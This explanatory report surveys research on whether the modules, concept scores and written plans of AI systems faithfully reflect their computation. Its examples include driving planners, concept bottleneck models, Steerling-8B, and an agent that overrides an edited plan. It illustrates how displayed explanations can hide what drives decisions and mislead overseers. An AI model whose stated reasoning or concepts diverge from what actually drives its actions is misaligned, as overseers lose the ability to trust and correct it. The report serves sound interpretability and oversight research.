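Experts drew the correct boxes for every step of 536 examples from NLVR2, a benchmark in which a sentence describes a pair of photographs. A box selected by a module counted as right if it overlapped enough with one the experts had drawn. The score, F1, combines the share of selected boxes that were right with the share of the experts' boxes that the module found. Because the detector's boxes didn't always fit the experts' boxes, even perfect modules could score at most 0.89. The researchers supplied the correct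 program for each example, so errors in translating the sentence into a program could not lower the score.

The network with the most flexible *count* module classified 71.2% of the sentences correctly, almost as many as a comparable network without modules (71.7%). The modular network's faithfulness score was 0.11. In one example, *find* produced meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, but *count* still output the correct number, three.

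### Restricting and supervising the modules

The flexible *count* could do this because it received the visual features of the boxes as well as the probabilities. It could in effect redo the finding and filtering itself, so training put little pressure on the other two modules to be correct. Subramanian and colleagues tried a *count* that only adds up the probabilities. If its total is too high, training can lower it only by changing what *find* and *filter* produce. But a plain sum counts a dog twice when two boxes overlap, and twenty boxes that contain no dog, at 5% each, add one dog to the total. A third version allows for overlap and ignores unlikely boxes. It has fewer than 300 adjustable numbers and receives no visual features.

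Another remedy was to blank out every word that was not part of a module's own instruction. The network computes its representation of each word from the whole sentence, so the vector for "dogs" may include information about "black". In one example, blanking out the other words corrected a *find* module that had missed all the llamas in a picture, presumably because the sentence mentioned eating and no llama was eating.

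Berlot-Attwell (2021), in *Neuro-Symbolic VQA*, explains why designers gave modules access to the text. In the first module networks, every concept had its own module, so nothing the network learned about finding dogs could help it find wolves. Later designs used one *find* module for everything and a vector computed from the question to specify what to find. That made learning more efficient, but it also meant that a module that should look to the left of a cube could look for red things there.

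The last remedy was to train *find* and *filter* beforehand on another dataset, with questions such as "Are there any red cars?" and labelled boxes. The results on NLVR2 were as follows:

| Network | Correct answers | Faithfulness (ceiling 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| No modules | 71.7% | not applicable |
| Flexible *count* | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Plain sum | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| *Count* that allows for overlap | 69.6% | 0.28 |
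| The same, with hidden words | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with earlier training | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with both | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The best combination lowered accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and brought faithfulness little more than halfway to the ceiling. Faithfulness also varied widely by object, averaging 0.71 when the instruction was to find dogs, which are common in the data, but 0.05 for safety pins. Someone who tested the module on dogs and then relied on it for rarer objects would be badly misled.

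The researchers ran similar experiments on DROP, a set of questions about passages such as football reports. They scored faithfulness so that a module got a lower, better score when it gave more probability to the correct words. To answer a question about the longest touchdown, *find* should mark every touchdown and another module should pick the longest. Without the sorting and comparison modules, *find* had to pick the longest touchdown itself, and the faithfulness score worsened from 6.5 to 8.4.

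They also tested an opaque module that predicts the answer directly from the passage, for questions that the other modules can't express. This module raised the network's score from 60.8 to 63.5 but worsened its faithfulness score from 6.9 to 9.5. Whenever the program uses it, the readable modules get no training, and the language model underneath them learns to do the reasoning internally. Adding a catch-all module for difficult cases may therefore make the other modules less trustworthy.

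Improving faithfulness did not always lower accuracy. When the researchers also trained on correct outputs for some of the text modules, generated with simple heuristics, faithfulness improved from 11.2 to 6.5 (lower is better) and the score rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7.

The evidence is mixed on whether faithful modules also cope better with unfamiliar questions. If they did, the case for modules would be stronger. On photographs, the researchers tested longer programs, programs with more filters, and new combinations of modules. The faithful networks did no better, and the least faithful one tended to do best. On text, they trained a network on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised its score from 32.3 to 78.3.

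Berlot-Attwell describes another test with recombined questions, in which one module network failed even when it received the correct programs. A later design that passed only short vectors between modules did almost perfectly on most of the questions. The two designs differed in several other ways, so the short vectors may not explain the improvement. Berlot-Attwell also describes a system that replaces most of the trained modules with fixed code. Training can't change what its *filter* step does, but a network still has to learn what "red" looks like.

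### Right answers from wrong symbols

A system can reach right answers from wrong symbols even if all its reasoning is fixed and correct. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, review these reasoning shortcuts. Many neurosymbolic systems calculate the probability of an answer like this:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | c, K) · p(c | x)

Here x is the input, such as a photograph, and y is the answer. K stands for the rules, and c is one possible set of concepts, such as "pedestrian, no red light". The network supplies p(c | x), the probability of those concepts given the input. The rules supply p(y | c, K), the probability of the answer given those concepts. The sum runs over every possible c. Training rewards the system for giving the right answer a high p(y | x), and usually nobody labels c.

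A small example shows the consequence. The input is two pictures, each of a handwritten 0 or 1, and the answer is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they match. Logicians write this rule as y = c1 XOR c2. Suppose that the network reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

| Digits in the pictures | Digits the network reports | Answer from the rule | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
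| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

For a picture of 1 and 0, a correct network puts all its probability on c = (1, 0), and the flipped network puts all of it on c = (0, 1). The rule gives the answer 1 for either pair, so p(y = 1 | x) is 1 for both networks. Training cannot distinguish the two networks, and more examples won't help, because the table already contains every possible case.

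A network that reads both pictures together has more possible shortcuts. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give the answer 0, so the network can output either pair for either input and still get the answer right. That makes four ways to read these two inputs. The pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which give the answer 1, allow another four. Of the 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, one is correct and 15 are shortcuts. If the network has to read each picture separately, the flip is the only shortcut.

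Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, also study systems that satisfy a rule by ensuring that it never applies. One of their tasks removes the labels from all handwritten sixes and instead supplies the rule that a picture is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule without learning anything about sixes if it never classifies an upside-down picture as a 9. Their remedy, which ties each output of the network to exactly one logical statement, significantly reduced both kinds of shortcut on tasks with handwritten digits.

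### A pedestrian reported as a red light

Marconato and colleagues use the driving rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" to show when a shortcut becomes dangerous. In their example, the network has learned to report pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians. The car still stops whenever it should, so nobody who monitors only its driving would notice that its explanations are wrong.

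Now suppose a company installs the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule allowing it to drive through red lights in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The rule is sensible and the network works as it did before, but when a person steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", so the rule allows the ambulance to keep going.

A reasoning shortcut makes modules less independent than Parnas wanted, because the error stays harmless only until somebody changes the rules. It can also undermine a mathematical proof about the system. Engineers might prove that the car always stops when its "pedestrian" symbol is on, but if the symbol actually responds to red lights, the proof doesn't show that the car stops for pedestrians.

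Marconato and colleagues point out that shortcuts don't matter to someone who only wants accurate answers under the original rules and conditions. They also find it hard to estimate how common shortcuts are in real applications, though researchers have found them in many benchmarks, including one built from dashcam images.

### What each remedy requires

Four things make shortcuts possible: rules that give the same answer for different concepts, training examples that omit informative combinations, a training objective that scores only the answers, and a network flexible enough to learn the wrong reading. Changing any of them can help. For instance, a network that learns to add digits from only 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4, and still get both sums right. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 prevents this, because the first sum determines the value of 5 and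 the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

Adding a second task may not rule out every misreading. Suppose the network must also determine whether the first digit is larger than the second. This rules out the misreading above, which makes 3 smaller than 2. But the network could still read 3 as 4 and 2 as 1 and get both the sums and the comparisons right.

The main remedies have different costs:

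| Remedy | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Label the concepts | People to label them, in the worst case for every combination | The network may still misread combinations without labels |
| Edit the rules | An expert who can find the ambiguity | Some rules, such as addition, can't change |
| Train on a second task | Right answers for that task | Other shortcuts may fit both tasks |
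| Read each object separately | A way to isolate the objects | Doesn't prevent the flip of 0 and 1 |
| Rebuild the input from the concepts | An extra network and visually distinct concepts | Allows swapped names, and is impractical for street scenes |
| Compare inputs with labelled examples | A few examples per concept, and concepts that form clear groups | Has worked poorly on real driving images |
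| Train several networks to disagree | Five to ten concept networks | Reveals shortcuts but doesn't remove them |

*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) introduced the method that uses labelled examples. The method converts each image into a vector and averages the vectors of each concept's labelled examples into a "prototype". It then assigns a new image to the concept with the nearest prototype. On a digit-adding task, the method raised an existing system's concept score from 4% to 96% with one labelled image per digit. With labels on every image that contained a 4 or a 9, but no other remedy, the same system scored 1%.

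Their result on dashcam images was much weaker. They labelled 126 images with 21 concepts each, and the concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16, with large differences between runs. The method also needs a labelled example of nearly every concept. In a puzzle with coloured shapes, the score fell from 0.94 to 0.65 when one concept had no labelled example, and to 0.42 when two had none. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies that researchers have tried on the dashcam benchmark, including full concept labels, and none removed every shortcut.

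The last remedy in the table is meant to warn people about the shortcuts that remain. Developers train several networks that all give right answers but interpret the concepts as differently as possible. In the driving example, one network might label pedestrians as red lights while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their outputs then gives low confidence for pedestrians and red lights but high confidence for green lights, on which all the networks agree. Ordinary neurosymbolic systems, by contrast, tend to give very high confidence even for concepts they have wrong.

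Many of these systems can't represent the right kind of uncertainty because they treat concepts as independent of one another. In the XOR task, a suitably uncertain network shown a 1 and a 0 would split its probability evenly between (1, 0) and (0, 1), which both lead to the right answer. A network that treats the digits as independent can only represent this uncertainty by giving each digit a 50% chance of being 1, so it also gives a quarter of its probability to (1, 1), which leads to a wrong answer.

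Engineers can also check before training whether a set of rules allows only the intended meanings. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that does this. In the paper's simplest example, a network has four outputs, which should stand for the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and fourth to add up to 3, and the second and third to do the same. Eight ways of assigning the four digits to the outputs satisfy these rules. Fixing the meaning of one output in each pair excludes the seven wrong ones.

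When the program finds a shortcut, a companion program adds rules until only the intended meanings remain. In favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of possible readings, but in the worst case people may have to label every ambiguous output. The check is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large set of rules. It applies only to systems with explicit rules, and it finds what those rules permit, which may differ from what a particular network has learned.

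### Modules in self-driving cars

Both designs have been tried on a much larger scale in automated driving. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current systems are modular, with separate software for perception, planning and control, and that more and more of these modules contain trained networks. Fixed interfaces let engineers test each module against its specification and update one without reapproving the whole car. Some networks only advise the driver, for example by recognising traffic signs and displaying them. Ullrich and colleagues argue that a network that controls the car must either never make an error or have a monitor that detects its errors and steps in.

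They also expect this module-by-module testing to reach a limit. Other drivers react to what the car does, so the module that predicts their movements and the module that plans the car's path increasingly have to exchange information in both directions. Every value they exchange may be within its permitted range while the exchange as a whole leads to bad driving. A perception module can also do its job and still leave out information the car needs to drive safely. A free lane beside a school bus at the end of the school day may look much like a free lane on a motorway, but the car should drive more slowly beside the bus.

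Some driving planners are trained end to end but still contain perception modules. Two well-known examples, UniAD and VAD, turn camera images into a planned path, with modules in between that detect objects, map the road and predict how other vehicles will move. An engineer can display what these modules detect, but that doesn't show whether the planner uses the same information.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that it used remarkably little of it. They worked with nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, and with "open-loop" tests, which compare a planned path with the one the human driver took. A planner's mistakes have no consequences in such a test, since the recording continues regardless. Li and colleagues built a small network, Ego-MLP, that has no cameras. It receives only the car's speed, acceleration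 and heading, plus a driving command. They compared it with versions of UniAD and VAD whose planners also receive the car's own motion:

| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Collisions | Paths that hit the edge of the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| Straight ahead at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |

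The network without cameras was about as good as the other two on the usual measures, distance and collisions. Li and colleagues then gave VAD blank images. Its perception failed completely, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they instead changed its speed input to 100 metres per second, it planned wildly impractical paths.

This failure is different from the one in the dog example. A perception module can detect every pedestrian correctly and still have little effect on where the car goes. An engineer watching the display wouldn't notice this during ordinary driving. Once a human driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, a planner can predict more braking from the car's falling speed alone, and the display shows the pedestrian at the same moment. Only an intervention, such as blanking the cameras, can show whether the planner's prediction depends on the detected pedestrian or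 just on the car's speed.

Li and colleagues blame the tests as well as the planners. The car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, so continuing as before is usually right. Because the usual measures also barely penalise a path that leaves the road, they added the measure in the last column of the table. Both planners with cameras did better than Ego-MLP on this measure, so perception did contribute something that the older measures did not show.

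### Better tests of what the planner uses

Later work supports the finding but suggests that better design can help. *MAP* (2025) reports that disabling the outputs of several perception modules in an existing planner made little difference, and the researchers suspect that its design did not use those outputs effectively. In their own planner, removing the mapping module's output substantially hurt performance. They think their planner had more collisions because they had left out the modules that track other vehicles and predict their movements, which would mean that those modules had been useful in the existing planner.

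*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) tests whether the problem is in UniAD's perception or in its planner. The researchers froze the perception modules and passed their outputs to sixteen textbook path planners. The best of these came within 0.735 metres of the human's path on average, compared with 0.947 metres for UniAD's own learned planner in the same test. UniAD's perception therefore gave a conventional planner enough information to work with. But this was another open-loop test on nuScenes, and the textbook planners also received the car's own motion, so the distances alone don't show how much they relied on perception. Textbook planners are easier to oversee because engineers can read how they use each detected object.

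Closed-loop tests are harder to pass by continuing as before, because the car's actions change what happens next. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) finds that compressing what perception passes to the planner makes closed-loop driving substantially more robust. This resembles the success of the module network that passed only short vectors. However, an engineer may find a short vector no easier to interpret than a long one.

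Adding perception modules to newer planners also seems to help a little in difficult situations. *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) compares planners with and without an added module on 5,912 hard scenes. One planner scored below 50 with the module, without it, or both in 2,081 scenes. Among these, adding the module changed the score by at most five points in 1,547 scenes, raised it by more than five in 306, and lowered it by more than five in 228. The other planners also gained more often than they lost.

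An engineer still can't tell from a better driving score whether the planner responds to the objects on the display. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) therefore proposes directly measuring how much a planner causally relies on the scene. To test a single case, an engineer could delete a detected pedestrian from the perception module's output, leave the car's speed unchanged, and see whether the car still slows down in the planned path.

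## Whether information gets around the designed interface

A module can do its named job and still pass on information that its label doesn't cover. In the travel agent, a remark about a loyalty card reached the chooser in a message missing from the log. In a trained network, a logged number can also carry extra information. Researchers call this leakage and have studied it most closely in concept bottleneck models, where the interface is a short list of scores.

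### How a concept bottleneck works

A concept bottleneck model might identify a bird in two steps. An encoder converts a photograph into scores for concepts such as "black wings" and "medium-sized". An answer head then predicts the species from those scores alone. If the encoder gives "black wings" a score of 0.9 but a birdwatcher sees that the wings are brown, she can change the score to 0, and the head will predict the species again from the corrected scores.

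In 2020, Koh and colleagues described three ways to train such a model on photographs that people have labelled with the true concepts c and the right answer y. L_c measures the error in the concept scores and L_y the error in the answer:

| Scheme | What training minimises |
|---|---|
| Independent | L_c(g(x), c) for the encoder and, separately, L_y(f(c), y) for the head, which learns from the true concepts |
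| Sequential | L_c(g(x), c) for the encoder, then L_y(f(g(x)), y) for the head, which learns from the finished encoder's scores |
| Joint | λ · L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) for both at once |

The weight λ determines how much the concept labels affect training. When λ is 0, they have no effect, and the model is an ordinary end-to-end network. In joint training, errors in the answer also change the encoder, so it learns to produce scores that improve the head's answers as well as match the labels.

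### Half a bit too much

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with mutual information. I(a; b) is the number of bits by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. With c for a true concept and ĉ for the model's score, they distinguish two kinds:

- Concepts-task leakage: I(ĉ1; y) > I(c1; y). The score carries more information about the answer than the true concept does.
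- Interconcept leakage: I(ĉ1; ĉ2) > I(c1; c2). Two scores carry more information about each other than the true concepts do.

One of their test tasks is y = c1 OR c2, so the answer is 1 if either concept is present. Suppose c1 and c2 are independent and each is present half the time. The answer is then 1 in three cases out of four, which makes its uncertainty

H(y) = −¾ log2(¾) − ¼ log2(¼) = 0.811 bits

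Learning that c1 is 1 determines y, while learning that c1 is 0 leaves y equally likely to be 0 or 1, which is one bit of uncertainty. On average half a bit remains, so without leakage c1 carries 0.811 − 0.5 = 0.311 bits about y.

Now suppose that the encoder produces these scores for c1:

| True c1 | True c2 | Answer y | Score for c1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
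| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

Rounding the scores gives the correct c1 every time, so the symbol isn't wrongly grounded. But each score also reveals c2, so the head can compute y from the c1 score alone. The score therefore carries all 0.811 bits of information about y, 0.5 of which are leaked. It also carries a full bit about c2, whereas the true value of c1 carries none.

A person who saw 0.90 for one picture and 0.99 for another would probably interpret the difference as one of confidence, but it encodes c2. This difference doesn't affect the answer, which is 1 in both cases, but the difference between 0.01 and 0.10 does.

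The harm appears when someone edits a displayed score. Suppose c1 is absent and c2 is present, so the score for c1 is 0.10. The head correctly outputs 1 because it has learned to do so whenever this score is above 0.05. A reviewer looks at the picture, confirms that c1 is absent, and sets its score to exactly 0. The head then outputs 0, which is wrong, even though the reviewer's edit was accurate.

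Parisini and colleagues give a medical example in which a model recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the model's concepts, so the model may learn to encode evidence of spread in its scores for other concepts. A doctor who then corrects the tumour grade could change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

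### Measuring leakage

To compare models, Parisini and colleagues turn the first kind of leakage into a score between 0 and 1:

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ1; y) − I(c1; y)] / H(y))

In the example, this is 0.5 / 0.811, or about 0.62. It is averaged over all the concepts, and a similar score, ICL, measures leakage between pairs of concepts. Both scores require a test set with true concept labels.

They then checked whether these scores predict what happens when people correct a model's concepts. They gave each model's head the true value of every concept and compared its accuracy with that of a new head trained on true concepts from the start. A model that passes no extra information through its concepts should do as well as the new head. On pictures of simple 3D shapes, two models both predicted every concept and every answer correctly, so ordinary accuracy tests would have given them the same score.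 When given the true concepts, one did as well as the new head and the other did 67 percentage points worse.

Across eight test settings, the correlation with this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 for CTL, from 0.41 to 0.86 for ICL, and from −0.06 to 0.82 for an older measure, which trains a small network to predict one concept from another's score. The older measure also indicated leakage in models that cannot leak in this way because their developers trained the two parts independently and rounded every score to 0 or 1.

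Both new measures did worst on photographs of skin lesions, one of only two real-world datasets in the comparison. A correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation between models. The scores can help a developer choose between designs, but anyone who plans to rely on corrections should still test the corrections themselves.

### What makes models leak

Weak supervision is the most obvious cause of leakage. When λ is small, training rewards scores that help with the task more than scores that are accurate. Raising λ reduces leakage but does not eliminate it, and when λ is above about 10, the model may learn the task badly or leak more.

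Leakage also increases when a score can take more values than the concept needs. Black wings are either present or absent, but a probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and a logit (the number from which a network calculates a probability) can be any number. Models that passed logits leaked more than models that passed probabilities, and stronger supervision helped the logit models less.

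An incomplete list of concepts has a similar effect, because information that the task requires but the list omits can only pass through the existing scores. When Parisini and colleagues removed a large fraction of the concepts from each dataset, leakage increased in 14 of 15 comparisons.

The last cause of leakage is a head that is too simple for its task. Developers often choose a linear head, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, because anyone can read the weights. But a linear head can't compute every function. For instance, it can't detect when exactly one of two concepts is present, so joint training may move that calculation into the scores. When the researchers gave linear heads tasks that were too complicated for them, leakage increased in seven of nine comparisons. Choosing a head for its readability can therefore make the scores less accurate as measures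 of their concepts.

Many newer designs replace each score with a vector. In a concept embedding model, the encoder produces two vectors per concept, one for "present" (v⁺) and one for "absent" (v⁻), and a probability p that determines the mixture that the head receives:

v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻

Training compares only p with the concept label, so the vectors can contain anything else about the photograph that helps the head. They have much more room for it than a single number does. Agents that exchange vectors instead of text raise a similar problem.

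Parisini and colleagues found that these models became more accurate as their vectors carried more information about the answer, whether or not their concepts were accurate. They also cite an earlier experiment on bird photographs in which removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy on species essentially unchanged. If most of the concepts can be removed without affecting the answers, the ones shown can't explain much about those answers. Stronger supervision made p cleaner, but each vector came to carry more information about the other concepts.

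Corrections are also harder to interpret in these models. During training, developers occasionally set p to its true value at random. The encoder can then learn to put more information about the answer into whichever vector the true value would select. Parisini and colleagues found this on two of their five datasets. A correction may therefore improve the answer by selecting the vector with more of this information, which has little to do with whether the wings are black.

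### The case for letting some information through

Parisini and colleagues advise developers to train several heads, both simple and complex, on the true concepts before building anything else. If no head predicts the answer well and nobody can supply more concepts, they would conclude that the task doesn't suit a concept-based model.

Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work that introduced concept embedding models, thinks this standard would exclude most real tasks (*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, 2026). Concept labels are expensive, he argues, and nobody can foresee every concept that a future task will need. A list without "scales", for example, makes it hard to recognise reptiles. If a model must be accurate even when its concept list is incomplete, the missing information has to reach the head somehow.

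He calls leakage "benign" when it meets two conditions. The extra information R must cover what the concepts C leave out, which he writes as I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The information about each concept must also stay in a known place, so that a person who corrects "black wings" changes that and nothing else. To encourage this, he adds another term to the training loss, which is the error in the answer after somebody has corrected every concept:

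L_int = average of L_y(f(g(x with all concepts set to their true values)), y)

The head can't reduce this error by relying on quirks in the concept scores, because the true values have replaced those scores. It has to learn what the true values mean and get any other information it uses from R.

His main experiment uses CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 labelled attributes. He kept only 22 of the attributes, to imitate an incomplete list, and compared two models. The first has only the 22 concept scores and uses independent training. The second adds 500 unlabelled activations (numbers with no assigned meaning) and trains with a heavy weight on L_int:

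| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled activations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species, before any corrections | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of concept scores (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Overlap with the five most important inputs of a 22-concept model | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The second model also became more accurate as people corrected its concepts, and after several corrections it outperformed the first model after all 22. The last row compares the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. Two copies of the first model, trained from different random starting points, had an average of 4.45 of these inputs in common, and the second model shared almost as many with the first. Without L_int, the overlap fell to 2.01, and similar models hardly responded to corrections.

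This disproves the general claim that leakage makes corrections useless. Espinosa Zarlenga goes further, writing that because the leaky model offers the same concepts and gives much better answers, "we struggle to see an argument for selecting the non-leaky CM".

He is right when the user is a birdwatcher. A partial explanation does her no harm, because she wants the species, can check the answer against a field guide, and improves it with her corrections.

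An overseer may have a reason to choose Espinosa Zarlenga's 22-concept model, even though it is wrong about half the time. Its answers depend on 22 visible numbers and a head whose weights anyone can read, so an overseer can trace every answer back to those numbers. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. But in this model, the incomplete list provides too little information to get the species right, without preventing an overseer from tracing the answers.

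In the leaky model, by contrast, the reason for an answer may not be on the list. The two models must disagree on at least a quarter of the photographs, because their accuracies differ by almost 26 points. Their concept scores are about equally good, so the unlabelled activations probably account for much of that difference. Suppose one of those activations responds to water in the background, which is a good clue for a seabird. L_int does not discourage this, since the clue reduces the error. An overseer who saw 22 correct concepts and a correct species would not know that the model might fail on a gull in a car park.

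The overlap in important inputs doesn't rule this out. If five concepts each have a weight of 1, they can add at most 5 to a species' total. Five hundred activations with a weight of 0.02 each can add 10, although none would appear among the top five inputs.

In another experiment, he chose 22 neurons in an ordinary network and trained it with L_int, without separately training it to predict the concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections on those neurons, although its answers could also draw on many others. Responding to corrections therefore doesn't show that all the information a network uses passes through the corrected neurons.

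Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that users can't fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning and that leakage may severely weaken corrections when conditions differ from those in training. He leaves the safety arguments aside because hidden clues are a problem for neural networks in general. That is a reasonable limit for his paper, but an overseer needs to know about those clues even if other networks have them too. An engineer could look for them by holding the 22 concepts fixed, changing the background, and counting how often the predicted species changes.

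### Steerling-8B

The problem of incomplete concept lists is most extreme in language models, because no list covers everything people write about. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes an attempt to build a concept interface into a language model called Steerling-8B. The model has eight billion parameters and generates text by filling in masked positions in blocks of 64, instead of writing one word at a time.

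The company first used language models to tag millions of documents and merged the tags into 33,732 concepts, most of them topics. It then trained Steerling to recognise these "known" concepts in passages of text. Another 101,196 "discovered" concepts have no labels in advance, and the model learns them during training. Both sets sit between the main network and the output head. If h is the vector that the main network produces at some position, the head receives

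k + u + ε, where ε = h − k − u

Here k is the sum of the active known concepts' vectors, u is the same sum for the discovered concepts, and ε is the residual, which the concepts don't capture. The head is linear, so each possible word's score is exactly the sum of a known part, a discovered part and a residual part.

Guide Labs reports that the concepts carry 87.6% of the output and the residual 12.4%. It calculates the concepts' share as

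(|known| + |discovered|) / (|known| + |discovered| + |residual|)

and averages this over many predictions. From smaller models, the company had expected about 92%.

The figure combines known and discovered concepts, so it doesn't indicate how much of the output passes through concepts with labels fixed in advance. Nor does a small residual mean a small effect on decisions. Suppose Steerling played the checker in the travel agent and had to choose between two words, with these invented scores:

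| Word | Known | Discovered | Residual | Total | Concepts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "approved" | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.9 | 7.9 | 89% |
| "blocked" | 4.0 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 7.3 | 99% |

The known concepts favour "blocked", and so do all the concepts together (7.2 for "blocked", 7.0 for "approved"). But adding the residual makes "approved" win, which an overseer would miss if they saw only that concepts carried at least 89% of each score. Steerling at least reports the size of the residual, whereas the bird model gives no such figure for its 500 activations.

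Guide Labs names the discovered concepts afterwards, based on which words each one makes more likely, according to its paper *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026). Examples include British spellings, words for "you" in six languages, and broken characters. On the company's measure of coherence, most discovered concepts score between 0.20 and 0.30, and most known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. These names describe how a concept affects the output, but not what activates it. A concept that promotes "sorry" might respond to an angry customer or to a legal threat.

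### Why the residual stayed

An earlier description of the design, *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual. The head received only k + u, and the paper said that "every prediction must go through concepts". Guide Labs later tested both versions in a model of about a billion parameters and kept the residual. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, levelled off at about 31% without the residual, compared with 36% with it.

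Adding k, u and ε gives back exactly h, so the head receives the same vector it would receive without the module. The module itemises what passes through the interface but doesn't restrict it. To discourage the model from relying on the residual, the company randomly dropped it during training, at first 10% of the time and later 30%. Steerling's design is close to what Espinosa Zarlenga recommends, which is to use readable concepts where possible and another channel for the rest.

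The company compared Steerling with six open models of similar size on seven benchmarks. Steerling averaged 51.6, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3) but well behind OLMo 2 7B (67.3). The six together averaged about 58, but each had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. They also differed in training data, so this comparison can't isolate how the concepts affect performance. To measure that effect, the company trained smaller models with and without the module and found that it reduced performance slightly, by an amount that did not grow with scale. That module included a residual, and an interface that carried only concepts would reduce performance more.

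### Whether the concepts cause anything

*Steerling-8B*, a short forum post, raises a different objection, that a model trained to produce readable concepts may learn to display them without using them to make decisions. The post doesn't test this, but the worry is reasonable because the perception displays in some self-driving systems had very little effect on the planned path.

The objection fails at the output head because the word's score is a sum that includes each concept's contribution. Removing a contribution of 0.3 lowers the score by exactly 0.3, provided the engineer holds the residual, ε, fixed. If the program recalculates ε after the edit, ε offsets the whole change and the output stays the same.

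The company also tested whether adding a concept changes the text. It chose 72 concepts at random, added each one's vector to the network's internal activity, and had another language model rate the results from 0 to 2. Without any change, the target concept scored 0.03. Adding the vector raised this to 1.07, more than the 0.91 from naming the concept in the prompt, but the text became much less fluent (0.97 compared with 1.59). Some rarer concepts never became active, however strongly the company added their vectors. Further training, partly on responding to such changes, raised the concept score to 1.25 and fluency to 1.06. The concepts can therefore influence what Steerling writes, but the test didn't measure how much they do so when nobody adds them.

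The objection is stronger for the computation before the head. The main network does most of its computation before the module divides h into concepts, and the division doesn't show how the network arrived at h. A label can also be incomplete. Guide Labs gives the example of a concept called "sports" that also encodes gender. The concept's numerical contribution would be exactly right, but a reader couldn't tell from the label that it included gender. The company trained the known and discovered concepts to carry different information, but the penalty it used detects only linear overlap. That overlap rose sharply late in the main training run before further training reduced it.

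The company doesn't claim that people can understand the whole model. In one of its examples, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling advises spreading the risk. The concepts that contribute most to the answer include "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These identify the subject of the answer, but they would probably be just as active if Steerling had advised buying the stock.

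## Whether an agent's written steps drive its actions

A language-model agent's log contains whole sentences, such as "book the fastest trip under 500 euros", so it seems more informative than Steerling's concepts. Those sentences help an overseer only if the agent acts on them. Engineers can test this by editing, deleting or swapping a written plan, a memory or a piece of reasoning and checking whether the agent's actions change.

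*Project Ariadne* (2026) writes the replacement of one step in an agent's reasoning as do(s_k = s′_k), where s_k is the original step and s′_k contradicts it. The agent regenerates every later step from the replacement, and the engineer compares the new answer with the old one.

### One edited plan

Suppose the travel agent writes this plan: search for trips to Lisbon in June, discard any that cost more than 500 euros, and book the fastest of the rest. It finds the same three trips as before: A is the cheapest, B is the fastest within the budget, and C costs too much. It books B. An engineer changes "fastest" to "cheapest" in the plan and reruns the agent from there:

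| What the agent does | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| Books A | The plan drove the choice |
| Books B without comment | A habit, or other text in the prompt, drove the choice |
| Writes that the user wanted a fast trip, then books B | The agent overrode the plan and left a record of doing so |
| Books C, or stops | The edit disturbed the agent, but the plan's meaning didn't guide it |

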